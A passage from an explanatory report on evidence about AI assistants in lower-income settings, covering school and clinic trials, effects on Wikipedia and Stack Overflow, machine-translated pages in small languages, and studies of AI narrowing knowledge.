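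The strong and weak performers differed in which advice they put into practice. Differences in the questions they asked or the advice they received don't appear to explain this result. Suppose the assistant gives two shopkeepers the same five suggestions, of which two would each raise profits by 5% and three would each lower them by 5%. A shopkeeper who recognises and follows the two good ones gains 10%, while one who picks two at random loses 2% on average. The assistant would get the same score for accuracy in both shops.

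Poor judgement may not be the only reason weak performers chose worse advice. An owner with no savings might recognise that buying stock in bulk is the best suggestion and still have to try something cheaper. A loan would help that owner more than learning to evaluate AI answers.

### School trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

In schools, a teacher can help students choose what to ask and notice when an answer makes no sense. Two trials in West Africa tested AI assistants with this kind of support. Results from both are given in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out students' scores are. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

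De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, ran an after-school English programme in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Students, typically aged 15, worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then used GPT-4. Teachers supplied an opening prompt for each session that told Copilot to act as a tutor and not simply give answers. They also walked around to keep the pairs on task.

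After six weeks, students who had won a place in the programme by lottery scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those who had not on a paper test of English, AI and digital skills. The gain in English alone was 0.24. They also scored 0.21 higher on the school's ordinary English exam, which covered the whole year's material, so their gains weren't limited to what the programme's own test covered.

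The trial can't show how much of this gain came from the assistant, because the comparison group got no extra lessons. Students in the programme could attend twelve 90-minute sessions, and at the average attendance rate of 72% they got about 13 extra hours of supervised English. The same number of hours with a teacher and a textbook might also have helped.

Many students also missed the final test. Among those offered a place, 64% took the test, compared with 50% of the comparison group. De Simone and colleagues report that the gain remained after they adjusted for this in two ways, but such a large loss of students is hard to correct for. Leaving out the largest school halves the main effect, to 0.16. San Martin and Sajid (2025), in a World Bank review of *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, reran the analysis and reproduced every exhibit, which rules out most calculation errors but not these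 problems with the design.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with a better comparison, involving 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose half the classrooms in each school and grade, and asked the teachers there to use Gemini in half their normal mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Gemini therefore replaced part of an ordinary lesson instead of adding hours after school. Teachers in both groups received the same training.

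Classes that used Gemini scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.49. Google had an interest in a good result, but it registered its analysis plan in advance, and an outside firm wrote and scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini. The result reflects the combined effect of planned lessons, work in pairs, class discussion and AI. Gemini was set to a guided learning mode, in which 76% of its messages contained questions to help students work things out and 2% gave direct solutions.

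Google and Fab AI estimate that the gain over eight weeks is worth 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. This implies that students in those countries usually improve slowly, by only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year, which makes the gain sound larger when it is expressed in years.

### Stronger students gained more

In both school trials, students who started ahead gained more. In Sierra Leone, each standard deviation in a student's starting score was associated with an extra gain of 0.195 standard deviations. A student who began one standard deviation below average would gain about 0.06, and a student who began one above would gain about 0.45. The gap between them would grow from 2 standard deviations to about 2.4.

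In Nigeria, students at every level of prior achievement benefited, but stronger and better-off students benefited more. Some students from poorer homes had hardly used a computer before, which may have slowed them down at first. Students with better exam results also attended more often. Girls gained more than boys, which helped make up for their lower starting scores. However, one low-scoring girls' school may account for much of the girls' larger gain.

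These gaps are between students in the same schools, so their widening isn't evidence that gaps between populations are widening too. A programme that helps the best students in Port Loko most could still narrow the gap between Sierra Leone and rich countries, if students there gain more from AI on average than students in rich countries do. Neither trial tested this, because neither included a rich country.

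### Why weaker workers gain more in some jobs

Research in companies has found the opposite pattern. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed over 5,000 customer support agents for a large software company. An AI assistant suggested replies during their chats with customers. Agents resolved 14% more issues per hour on average, but new and less skilled agents resolved 34% more, while the most experienced and skilled hardly improved. The company served American businesses, but many of the agents worked in the Philippines, so the difference from the African trials isn't simply one between rich and poor countries.

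| Setting | How people used AI | Was AI available when researchers measured the result? | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | Suggested replies to customers | Yes | Newer and weaker agents |
| Kenyan businesses | Advice on running a business | Yes | Stronger owners, while weaker ones lost |
| Nigerian schools | After-school English with a teacher present | No | Stronger and better-off students |
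| Sierra Leonean schools | Mathematics lessons planned by a teacher | No | Stronger students |

The task probably explains part of the difference. Support agents answer many similar questions, so a good answer for one customer often works for the next. The company's assistant was trained on earlier conversations, including those of its best agents, so it could pass their methods on to beginners. The best agents already used these methods and had little to learn from it. Business problems have no such standard answers, and what works for one shop in Nairobi may fail in another.

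People also need more judgement in some settings than in others. A support agent gets a suggested reply to the problem on the screen, and the customer soon complains if it doesn't work. A Kenyan shopkeeper has to choose among several plausible ideas and may not find out for weeks whether one was a mistake. Weak performers can benefit most from advice when they don't have to judge which parts are good before using it.

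Teachers could supply some of the judgement that weaker students lack. That might explain why no losses were reported for weaker students in Nigeria, while weaker entrepreneurs in Kenya did see losses. But the trials also differ in the users' ages, the subjects and the outcomes, so it isn't clear that teachers explain the different results. Even with teachers' support, stronger students gained more. Google and Fab AI suspect that motivation, reading ability and digital skills are the main obstacles for students who start behind, and don't expect more accurate models to remove them.

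Assistants can also help students who work without a teacher. In a trial in Ghana that De Simone and colleagues cite, students who could use an AI mathematics tutor on a phone for an hour a week gained 0.36 standard deviations more than students who couldn't. This gain is as large as those with teachers, though results from different tests and populations are hard to compare.

### Clinical advice in Nairobi

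Trained professionals should be better than most people at judging an assistant's advice. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an assistant called AI Consult that checks clinicians' notes during a visit and warns them about possible mistakes. Most clinicians who used it in the main trial were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and are not doctors. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

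The first results were encouraging. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), from Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without the assistant. Clinicians who used it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*.

A later randomised trial measured whether patients got better. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without the assistant, and followed 9,347 of their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the assistant and 2.0% of the others.

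The mix of clinics differed greatly between the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the assisted group and 9% of those in the other. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, the researchers estimated that the assistant lowered the odds of treatment failure by 23%, but the plausible range ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the assistant may not help patients at all.

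The assistant improved what clinicians wrote down. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis, treatment plan and notes appropriate when the clinician had the assistant, which agrees with the earlier study. But clinicians with and without the assistant didn't differ in how often they prescribed antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure, so some of the improvement may have been in the records rather than the care.

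Patients also had little room to improve, since treatment succeeded for about 98% of them with or without the assistant. In the simple model, *b* was so high that even a perfect assistant could have added only about 2 percentage points. The same tool might help more with sicker patients or in less capable clinics.

Clinicians also often didn't follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's most serious warnings and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought most of these decisions were unjustified. The quality of the answers was a poor guide to what these clinicians gained, since they may have lost some of the benefit by ignoring good advice. The same was true of the Kenyan entrepreneurs, who lost money by acting on bad suggestions.

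### Knowledge that remains without the assistant

An assistant can improve what people do without teaching them anything. A clinical officer who corrects a prescription after the assistant's warning helps the patient, but might make the same mistake tomorrow if the assistant is down. The Penda and Kenyan business studies measured performance while people still had the assistant. Students in the Nigerian study took their test with pencil and paper, so it measured what they could do without the assistant shortly after the programme ended.

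The two kinds of gain can conflict. De Simone and colleagues cite a Turkish study in which an assistant improved students' mathematics but could harm their long-term learning when they relied on it too heavily. A version with prompts designed to protect learning worked better. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes another study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more engagement with their work but did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods. Students may therefore misjudge how much an assistant is teaching them.

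Those results are unusual for the field. *The calculator analogy* reports that four large meta-analyses from 2025 found generally positive effects on achievement and knowledge, although the research is young and the studies differ widely in method. The two West African programmes were also designed to make students think. A student who just asks a free assistant for homework answers may learn much less than the students in those trials did.

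Marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared AI summaries with web search in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), which reports seven experiments with a total of 10,462 participants. People who learned about a topic from an AI summary developed shallower knowledge than those who used web search, even when both groups received the same core facts.

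Melumad and Yun argue that searching helps people understand information because they have to choose which links to open, compare the pages and put the information together themselves. An AI summary does this work for them. In *Learning with AI falls short compared to old fashioned web search*, Melumad writes that the ease of using AI may have a downside.

Participants in the experiments were paid, but their pay didn't depend on the quality of the advice they later wrote about the topic. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that people with a personal stake in the result might behave differently. Someone newly diagnosed with an illness would probably ask more questions than someone paid to read about a subject for a few minutes.

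Outside experiments, people don't always stop at the summary. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary browsing and found that after people took up AI assistants, they visited a wider range of websites and increasingly combined assistants with traditional search. This suggests that many users add an assistant to web search rather than replace search with it. The finding is compatible with Melumad and Yun's, since people can open more sites without learning more from them.

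That option depends on having a cheap connection and good pages to read. A student in Philadelphia who relies on summaries may lose some of the depth that an hour of searching would provide. A teacher in rural Sierra Leone who can't afford to load the pages loses much less, because a shallow explanation of photosynthesis may be the best one available. The loss Melumad and Yun found should therefore be greatest for people who already have good alternatives, which would tend to narrow gaps in knowledge.

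The depth of an answer still matters to people with few alternatives, because they often can't count on having the assistant next time. Someone who buys a day's access to AfriGPT every few months has to rely on memory in between. An answer that solves today's problem but teaches them nothing they can use later is worth less to them than to a subscriber who can ask again tomorrow.

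## What reliance on assistants does to local-language sources

If readers of local-language web pages switch to assistants, the pages could lose the people who maintain them. The feared feedback loop runs as follows:

1. People ask an assistant instead of visiting a website.
2. The website gets fewer visits.
3. Fewer visitors become editors, donors or subscribers.
4. The pages go out of date.
5. Later models learn less from the pages, and assistants find less when they search.

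Researchers have measured the fall in visits fairly well, at least for English Wikipedia. They know much less about what happens after visits fall, and about small languages.

### Fewer visits to Wikipedia

According to the Pew Research Center, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. The foundation blamed generative AI and AI summaries in search results. It also warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors (404 Media, *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*). In its draft plan for 2026–27, the foundation writes that nearly 90% of visitors used to arrive through Google and that this traffic is now in "structural decline".

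Wikipedia's yearly page views fell from 194 billion in 2016 to 177 billion in 2025, while the number of internet users grew by 83%, according to *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), a personal essay by a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board. These totals don't show what caused the fall. Henner calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire", and thinks that younger people's habit of scrolling through short fragments matters more. He also suspects that the figures overstate the human audience, because some bots are counted as people.

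*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) isolates one cause, Google's AI-written search summaries, called AI Overviews. Google began showing them to all American users in May 2024, but not to users in the European Union until 2025. The paper compares search-engine traffic to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with search-engine traffic to the German versions of the same articles and, separately, to the French versions.

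Visits to English Wikipedia articles fell by 5.5% relative to their German versions and 4.8% relative to their French versions, or roughly 100 million fewer visits a month. A relative fall of about 5% would occur if, for example, visits to an English article dropped from 1,000 to 900 while visits to its German version dropped from 100 to 95. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on readers who saw the summaries was probably larger.

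Chatbots also send few readers back to their sources. Henner cites research in which people clicked through to a website from 0.33% of chatbot answers, compared with 8.6% for Google Search. Local-language sites may get even fewer clicks when an assistant responds to a Turkish prompt by searching in English, as ChatGPT often did in Rudzki's data.

People who stop visiting a source may still get its information elsewhere. The Wikimedia Foundation estimates that 5 billion people encounter Wikipedia's content somewhere, including on other companies' products, while 1.5 billion read it on Wikipedia each month. Losing visits will harm knowledge later if the pages need those visits to maintain their quality.

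### Whether small editions lose more readers

*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) tracked 12 Wikipedia language editions from January 2021 to January 2024. Six were in languages spoken mainly where ChatGPT was unavailable for most of that time, such as Amharic, Persian and Vietnamese. The others were English, Arabic, Italian, Swedish, Urdu and Swahili. After ChatGPT's launch, the numbers of edits and editors didn't fall, and page views and visitors rose, but by less in the languages where people could use ChatGPT.

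This suggests that ChatGPT slowed growth, although the countries also differed in other ways. If more Ethiopians got online in 2023, for example, Amharic Wikipedia would have gained readers with or without ChatGPT. The data also end before Google added AI summaries to its ordinary search results. Reeves and colleagues emphasise the difference between languages with and without access to ChatGPT, rather than between large and small editions. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's study doesn't settle whether an edition's size matters either, because it uses two other large editions as the comparison.

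Indirect evidence suggests that large Wikipedia editions have lost more readers so far. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) compares new articles that resembled ChatGPT's own writing on a subject with articles that didn't. After ChatGPT's launch, views and edits hardly changed for the similar articles but rose for the others. Assistants seem to replace a page mainly when they can produce something similar. They have been worst at local facts and low-resource languages, so they have probably replaced fewer pages on those facts or in those languages. Swahili Wikipedia could therefore lose more readers as assistants get better at Swahili.

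Small Wikipedia editions are more vulnerable to losing editors than large ones. Zulu Wikipedia had 12,732 articles and 120 active registered users in September 2026. If 12 of those users, a tenth, left, the subjects they looked after might have no other editor, whereas a large edition that lost the same share would still have thousands of editors.

### From readers to editors and donors

The Wikimedia Foundation counts about 273,000 editors, or one for every 5,500 monthly readers, and 7.7 million donors, or one for every 195 readers. If editing fell in proportion to reading, 8% fewer readers would mean about 22,000 fewer editors. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because someone who only wanted to check a date was unlikely to become an editor.

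Readership seems to affect editing to some extent. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier research suggesting that a larger audience gives contributors more incentive to write and maintain articles. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026), a study of 25 years of English Wikipedia, cites a significant relationship between readership and the number of contributors. Its own data show an immediate drop in activity when ChatGPT came out. But on the pages where editors discuss articles and policy, they show no lasting change in the trend beyond what changes in article editing would predict.

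By Henner's figures, new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, an average decline of about 5% a year. Much of that decline probably happened before ChatGPT existed. Meanwhile, the number of edits rose by 37%, so the drop in newcomers hasn't yet reduced the work done on articles. Henner worries that this work now depends on fewer people, who will be hard to replace.

The Wikimedia Foundation hosts every language edition of Wikipedia and gets almost all of its revenue from individual donors, who mostly give in response to banners on the site. A fall in English traffic could therefore reduce the money available for Zulu Wikipedia, even if the Zulu edition keeps all its readers.

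Lost visits more directly hurt newspapers and other sites that sell advertising. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a publisher earns roughly $9 to $31 per thousand page views. At those rates, a local newspaper that lost 100,000 page views a month would lose about $900 to $3,100 in monthly revenue. Advertisers probably pay less in poor countries, but salaries there are lower too, so a newsroom might still have to cut a reporter.

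### Stack Overflow

The best-measured case of people leaving a public source for an assistant is Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared it with its Russian and Chinese counterparts and with two mathematics sites, all of which ChatGPT was less able to replace. They estimated that ChatGPT reduced posting on Stack Overflow by 15.6%, while their published version puts the fall at 25% within six months. Votes on the remaining posts stayed fairly stable, which suggests their average quality hadn't changed much.

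The mix of questions did change over a longer period. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) used AI to classify 54,600 questions by difficulty. Basic questions made up about 33% of the total before ChatGPT and 6.7% three years later. Even if the number of harder questions had stayed the same, the number of basic ones would have had to fall by about 86%.

*Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarises research showing that posts fell most for the most widely used programming languages, and that newer users accounted for much of the decline. Experienced contributors mostly stayed. Stack Overflow may therefore keep its experts for some time but lose the beginners who might have replaced them.

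Wikipedia may not be affected in the same way as Stack Overflow. Questions and answers on Stack Overflow remain for others to read, so when a programmer asks ChatGPT instead, the public record immediately loses an entry. Most people who look something up on Wikipedia add nothing to it, so the loss comes later and only through the few who would have become editors. Models also became good at programming early, partly because so much code was online, and programmers were among their first heavy users.

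Other forums have declined less. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) studied Reddit communities whose questions a model could answer directly, and its estimate rules out a fall of more than 3.4%. But a study it cites found an 8.3% fall in Reddit's advice communities, so the evidence conflicts even within one website. Reddit users may want other people's experience or company as well as an answer.

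Stack Overflow declined most in the programming languages that models had the most material to learn from, which is another reason to expect English sources to lose readers before Zulu ones.

### Whether the loop feeds on itself

The last links in this chain have the least evidence. Small Wikipedia editions with few editors do go out of date. Many, for example, still hadn't named San Francisco's new mayor. But they had few editors before assistants existed. To blame assistants, researchers would have to show that an edition lost readers to them, therefore lost editors, and then updated its pages less often.

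Developers can keep old copies of Wikipedia, so a 2020 article about a Ghanaian festival remains available for training even if nobody edits it again. A decline in local-language editing mainly threatens new knowledge, such as a change in the law, a new district governor or the closure of a clinic. Retrieval doesn't help if the only page in the language is out of date.

A loop also doesn't have to become a spiral. Suppose assistants initially cut visits to an edition by 10%, and that every 10% fall in visits eventually makes the pages bad enough to drive away another 2%. The losses are then 10%, 2%, 0.4% and so on. If *s* is the first loss and *g* is the fraction of each loss that comes back as a further one, the total is

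total loss = *s* / (1 − *g*)

The total loss is 12.5% if *g* = 0.2, not much more than the first loss, and 50% if *g* = 0.8. The value of *g* depends on how strongly readership affects editing, how strongly editing affects the pages, and how readers respond to worse pages. It could be close to zero in an edition where a few dedicated people do nearly all the work whatever the audience, and is probably higher for a newspaper that pays its reporters from advertising.

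### Machine-translated pages

Assistants and translation software can also damage a source by adding errors to it. Someone who doesn't speak a language well pastes a machine translation into that language's Wikipedia, and too few speakers read it to notice the mistakes. A developer then collects the page as training data. The next model learns the mistakes, and people use it to translate more pages.

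According to Global Voices (2026), MIT Technology Review found in 2025 that much of the online material in low-resource languages that developers use to improve their models is full of errors, because some of the websites contain uncorrected machine translations. Some of the people responsible wanted to narrow the gap between languages but didn't know the language well enough to check the translations.

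The same number of bad pages does more harm in a small language. A thousand nonsensical sentences would hardly affect what a model learns about English, but they would make up a tenth of the training examples for a language with only 10,000 sentences online.

Greenlandic, an official language with about 60,000 speakers, is an extreme case. Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close its Wikipedia, and *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* reproduces the reasons: only one or two Greenlandic people had contributed in two decades, most articles were short or unintelligible, and experimental Greenlandic translators and later AI tools such as Google Translate had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language.

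This edition never had a working community, so assistants didn't cause its decline by taking its readers. The case is better evidence of contamination, because machine-generated text remained where almost nobody could correct it. Closing the edition may prevent new errors, but it won't remove the old ones from copies that developers have already made.

It is hard to say how much of the web in low-resource languages is machine-made. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages and estimated that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share was higher in English than in other languages, and higher on sites with few links from important sites (27.5%) than on the best-connected ones (11.6%). Many small-language sites may have few such links, but that wouldn't show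 that they contain more AI text.

These averages can hide a serious problem in a particular language. The researchers made one correction for detection errors in English and another for all other languages as a group, so neither is specific to Zulu or Greenlandic. AI text is also much harder to detect outside English. One detector caught only about 15% of the AI text in a multilingual test, so the researchers used it only on English pages. They defined AI text as text that language models wrote or revised, which may exclude pages translated by older software.

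Translated pages don't always contaminate a model's training data. If the translation is good, a model can learn correct Bavarian even from the Bavarian pages that Pei and colleagues traced to German ones.

Contamination can also make models look better than they are. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) examined a translation test built from Wikipedia sentences. When the researchers replaced the reference translations with ones from a language model, most translation systems scored higher, and their ranking sometimes changed. If machine-made text gets into the tests for a small language, developers could see scores rise even though the models work no better for its speakers.

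### How assistants could add to the record

AI tools could instead help small Wikipedia editions, many of which had few readers or editors to lose. If an edition has had two native contributors in 20 years, a fall in recruitment can hardly make it worse, but a tool that lets one speaker do the work of five could change it completely. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of automated writing for Wikipedia, reports that editors in African languages struggle partly because they lack source material in those languages, and argues that these communities would benefit greatly from tools that help create articles.

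In 2025, a Korean Wikipedia editor released WikiVault, a tool that uses a language model to translate English articles or draft new ones from web sources. Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten of its users and analysed the edition's records for *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*. Only 55 people used WikiVault in its first ten months, but they used it to produce 11.1% of the edition's new articles and 27% of its added content. These articles were longer and more widely viewed than comparable ones.

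The tool also made editors spend more of their time reviewing articles, which began to appear faster than the community could check them. Editors organised extra reviews and eventually limited how much people could use the tool. WikiVault labels every edit, so reviewers could find its output, which they usually can't do with text pasted from a chatbot.

Most WikiVault users were experienced editors, and Korean has far more online text than Zulu or Greenlandic. The same tool would produce worse drafts in a language that models handle badly, and fewer people would be able to correct them. Editors also used WikiVault mainly to import articles from English, along with English editors' choices about what to include. It couldn't readily produce knowledge distinctive to Korean Wikipedia, so some editors put more of their own effort into writing that.

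Assistants could help people record local knowledge that isn't online in any language. A speaker could dictate an article instead of typing it, or a radio station could transcribe years of farming programmes. Suppose that transcribing an hour of speech by hand takes six hours and correcting a machine's draft takes two. A volunteer could then publish three times as much in the same time. If the draft is so poor that correcting it takes seven hours, transcribing by hand is faster, and publishing the draft uncorrected does harm. The benefit therefore depends on how well the assistant handles the language that needs the help.

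### What would show which effect is larger

Counting an encyclopedia's new articles could miss a decline in local coverage. Suppose a local-language edition publishes 100 new articles a month, all on local subjects. Assistants draw away some editors, who would have written 10 of those articles. The remaining editors use AI to add 40 more, made up of 36 translations about the wider world and 4 articles on local subjects. The monthly total rises from 100 to 130, while the number on local subjects falls from 100 to 94. Readers get a broader encyclopedia in their own language, but the world's record of their region grows more slowly.

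A useful study would therefore separate original local material from translations and have native speakers check samples of both. It would also track visits, new editors, corrections and the time editors spend reviewing. Developers don't improve every language at once, so researchers could compare editions before and after a model becomes good at their language, much as Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used the staggered arrival of AI Overviews. If visits and local articles both fell in the Swahili edition after Swahili answers improved greatly, but not in editions in similar languages that models still handled badly, that would be strong evidence for the loop.

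Researchers could measure the effect of contamination by training two copies of a small model, one on all the available text in a language and one on the same text without the suspected machine translations. Native speakers could then judge both models' answers. The copy trained without the translations might do better if the translations are bad enough, or worse if they still contain useful vocabulary. Repeating the test with text that speakers had corrected would show how much their corrections could improve the next model.

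## Whether reliance makes knowledge more alike across populations

If everyone consulted the same assistants, populations could end up with more equal knowledge while humanity as a whole knew less. For example, a rich population might know 80 facts about farming and a poor one 50, including 20 that nobody else knows, such as how a local bean copes with drought. Together they would know 100 facts. If both came to rely on an assistant, learned the same 90 of those facts from it and forgot the rest, each would know more than before and the gap between them would close, but nobody would know the other ten. Since assistants are weakest on local knowledge, most of those ten would probably have come from the poor population.

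Similar answers are a concern for questions with many good answers, such as why a war began, and for facts that only a few people know. They do no harm when a question has one right answer. Two clinics on different continents, for example, should get the same advice about the dose of a drug. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) likewise does not treat similar outputs as a problem in themselves.

### Counting the claims in AI answers

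Epistemic diversity is the variety of distinct claims and viewpoints in a body of answers or texts. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured it in 27 models released between late 2022 and August 2025. The study was first published in October 2025, and the figures here come from a later revision. It covered 30 general topics, such as democracy, and 125 topics specific to 12 countries, such as the Berlin Wall. The researchers used the same 200 prompts for every topic, such as a request for an essay about it, and collected 1.7 million responses in total.

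Another model broke these responses into 70 million separate claims. Software then put two claims in the same group if each implied the other. Similar wording would have been a poor guide, because a sentence that credits the mathematician Claude Shannon with founding information theory and one that denies it can score 0.94 out of 1 for similarity. The grouping was good, but about 14% of the ungrouped claims that were checked belonged in a group.

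The researchers scored each set of claims with a formula that ecologists use to measure the variety of species:

diversity = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

Here *p* is a group's share of all the claims, and Σ means adding up the results for every group. If a model makes four different claims equally often, the score is 4. If one claim makes up 70% of its output and the other three 10% each, the score falls to about 2.6, because most readers would see only the most common one.

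A varied source needs a larger sample to capture its rare claims, so samples of equal size would understate its variety. Wright and colleagues therefore used the number of claims that appeared only once or twice to estimate how complete each sample was. They then cut most samples to the same level of completeness.

They also applied the method to up to 40 of the top Google results for each topic. The web pages had an average diversity score of 3,110, about 19% higher than the best model, GPT-5, at 2,621. The true gap is probably larger, because some of the search samples were too incomplete to trim. However, diversity had risen over time in three of the four model families, with GPT-5 among the models that gained most, so newer assistants may have narrowed the gap further.

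Models scored about 940 on average when they answered from memory and about 660 points more when they could retrieve web pages. Small models also scored higher than large ones, perhaps because large models memorise more and repeat it. But the formula counts false claims the same as true ones, and small models tend to make more mistakes, so some of the variety in their answers may come from errors. Errors are less likely to explain the rise over time, since newer models are generally more accurate.

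The scores measure the range of claims available to a whole population of users. A person who reads one AI answer may still learn about more viewpoints than someone who opens one web page.

### Whose claims the answers contain

Retrieval added most to answers about the United States, India, Russia, France, China and the general topics. It added more when the web pages about a country were more varied, with a correlation of 0.73. Wright and colleagues ran all their searches from the American region, so local searches might have found more varied pages about the other countries.

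For eight countries, they also checked which claims in the models' answers appeared in English Wikipedia and which in the local-language Wikipedia. In five countries, the answers reflected the English edition significantly more than the local one. In the other three, the difference wasn't significant.

The prompts were in English, so these results don't show what a Korean speaker would get by asking about Korean history in Korean. English articles may also be longer, which would give the answers more claims to match. Still, someone who asks in English about another country is more likely to get the account written by English speakers than the one written by its own people. The topics all had reasonably good English Wikipedia articles, and subjects that only a local edition covers could fare worse.

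### Indian writers and American suggestions

An assistant can also make people's writing more alike, which matters for later readers and for models that learn from the text. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each wrote four short pieces in English, three about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. While they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans saw GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words, which they could accept with one key.

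To compare the essays, the researchers used software that turns each text into a list of numbers and scores how alike two texts are. The average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. The difference is 0.44 times the typical spread of the scores, an effect size between the conventional values for small (0.2) and medium (0.5).

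To find out whose writing had shifted, Agarwal and colleagues compared writers from each country who had AI with writers from the other who didn't. AI brought Indians' writing closer to unaided American writing (effect size 0.22) more than it brought Americans' writing closer to unaided Indian writing (0.12). Both effects are small. They are also less certain than they appear, because the significance tests treat thousands of pairs of essays as separate evidence, although the essays came from 118 people.

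A simple classifier gave a clearer result. It could tell Indian from American essays 90.6% of the time when they were written without AI and 83.5% of the time when they were written with it. For the leave requests alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, not far above guessing. These emails didn't mention festivals or dishes that could reveal the writer's country, so the suggestions must have changed the style as well as the subject. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the drop, because AI reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

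With AI suggestions, the content also changed in places. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. An essay written with suggestions was about lights, sweets, new clothes, gifts and family gatherings, most of which also apply to Christmas. Writers without AI gave regional recipes and side dishes for biryani, while those with AI praised its "rich flavors".

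The suggestions had less effect on which festival or food people chose. The system always suggested Christmas first, but 13.9% of Indians with AI wrote about it, compared with 12.5% of those without. Three Indians with AI chose sushi, while none of those without it did.

The experiment used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Most of the Indian participants had degrees and used an international crowdsourcing site, so they may not be typical. The experiment also tested autocomplete, which interrupts people as they write, rather than a chatbot they consult. Its main limitation is that it measured what people wrote rather than what they knew. The participants still knew how to celebrate Diwali, but readers who relied only on essays like theirs would learn less about the festival.

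### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Some researchers have asked what would happen if these effects built up over decades. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) simulates a community that chooses between easily obtained, conventional answers from AI and research that takes more effort but can also turn up unusual answers. He uses "knowledge collapse" to mean a progressive narrowing of the information people have and of what they think is worth looking for.

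The simulation represents all knowledge as a bell curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people decide whether to learn in the traditional way, learn from AI or do nothing. Traditional learning draws a point from anywhere on the curve. Learning from AI costs less but draws only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which leaves out nearly half of the curve. The community's shared knowledge is an estimate of the curve based on the latest 100 points.

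People are rewarded more when their point brings this shared estimate closer to the truth, which gives them a reason to look for rare ideas that others neglect. They gradually learn from earlier rounds how much reward each method brings. In the default version, every tenth round starts a new generation, which assumes that what the community currently knows is all there is and searches only within that range.

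Peterson measures the distance between shared knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. The results after nine generations were as follows.

| Price of AI compared with traditional learning | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.09 |
| 20% cheaper | 0.22 |
| 50% cheaper | 0.40 |

(The paper describes the last result as 3.2 times further from the truth than the first, but these distances imply about 4.4 times.)

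The most important assumption is how narrow the AI's answers are. If AI covers everything within two standard deviations of the mean, a low price does very little damage. The narrowing also stops getting worse over time if no new generations mistake current knowledge for all knowledge. If people quickly notice that rare ideas have become valuable, they return to traditional learning even when AI is much cheaper.

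It is hard to say how narrow real assistants are on this scale, though the rise in diversity that Wright and colleagues found suggests that they have become less narrow. Severe truncation could still be realistic for an oral tradition or a small town's history, which a model may not have learned at all. The reward for finding rare ideas may be less realistic, because someone who records a village's history seldom earns anything for it, and without that reward the loss would be worse.

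### Learning effort and shared knowledge

In Peterson's model, knowledge narrows because AI gives people a restricted range of ideas. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) show that shared knowledge could decline even if AI gives people excellent advice, because people stop doing the work that produces that knowledge.

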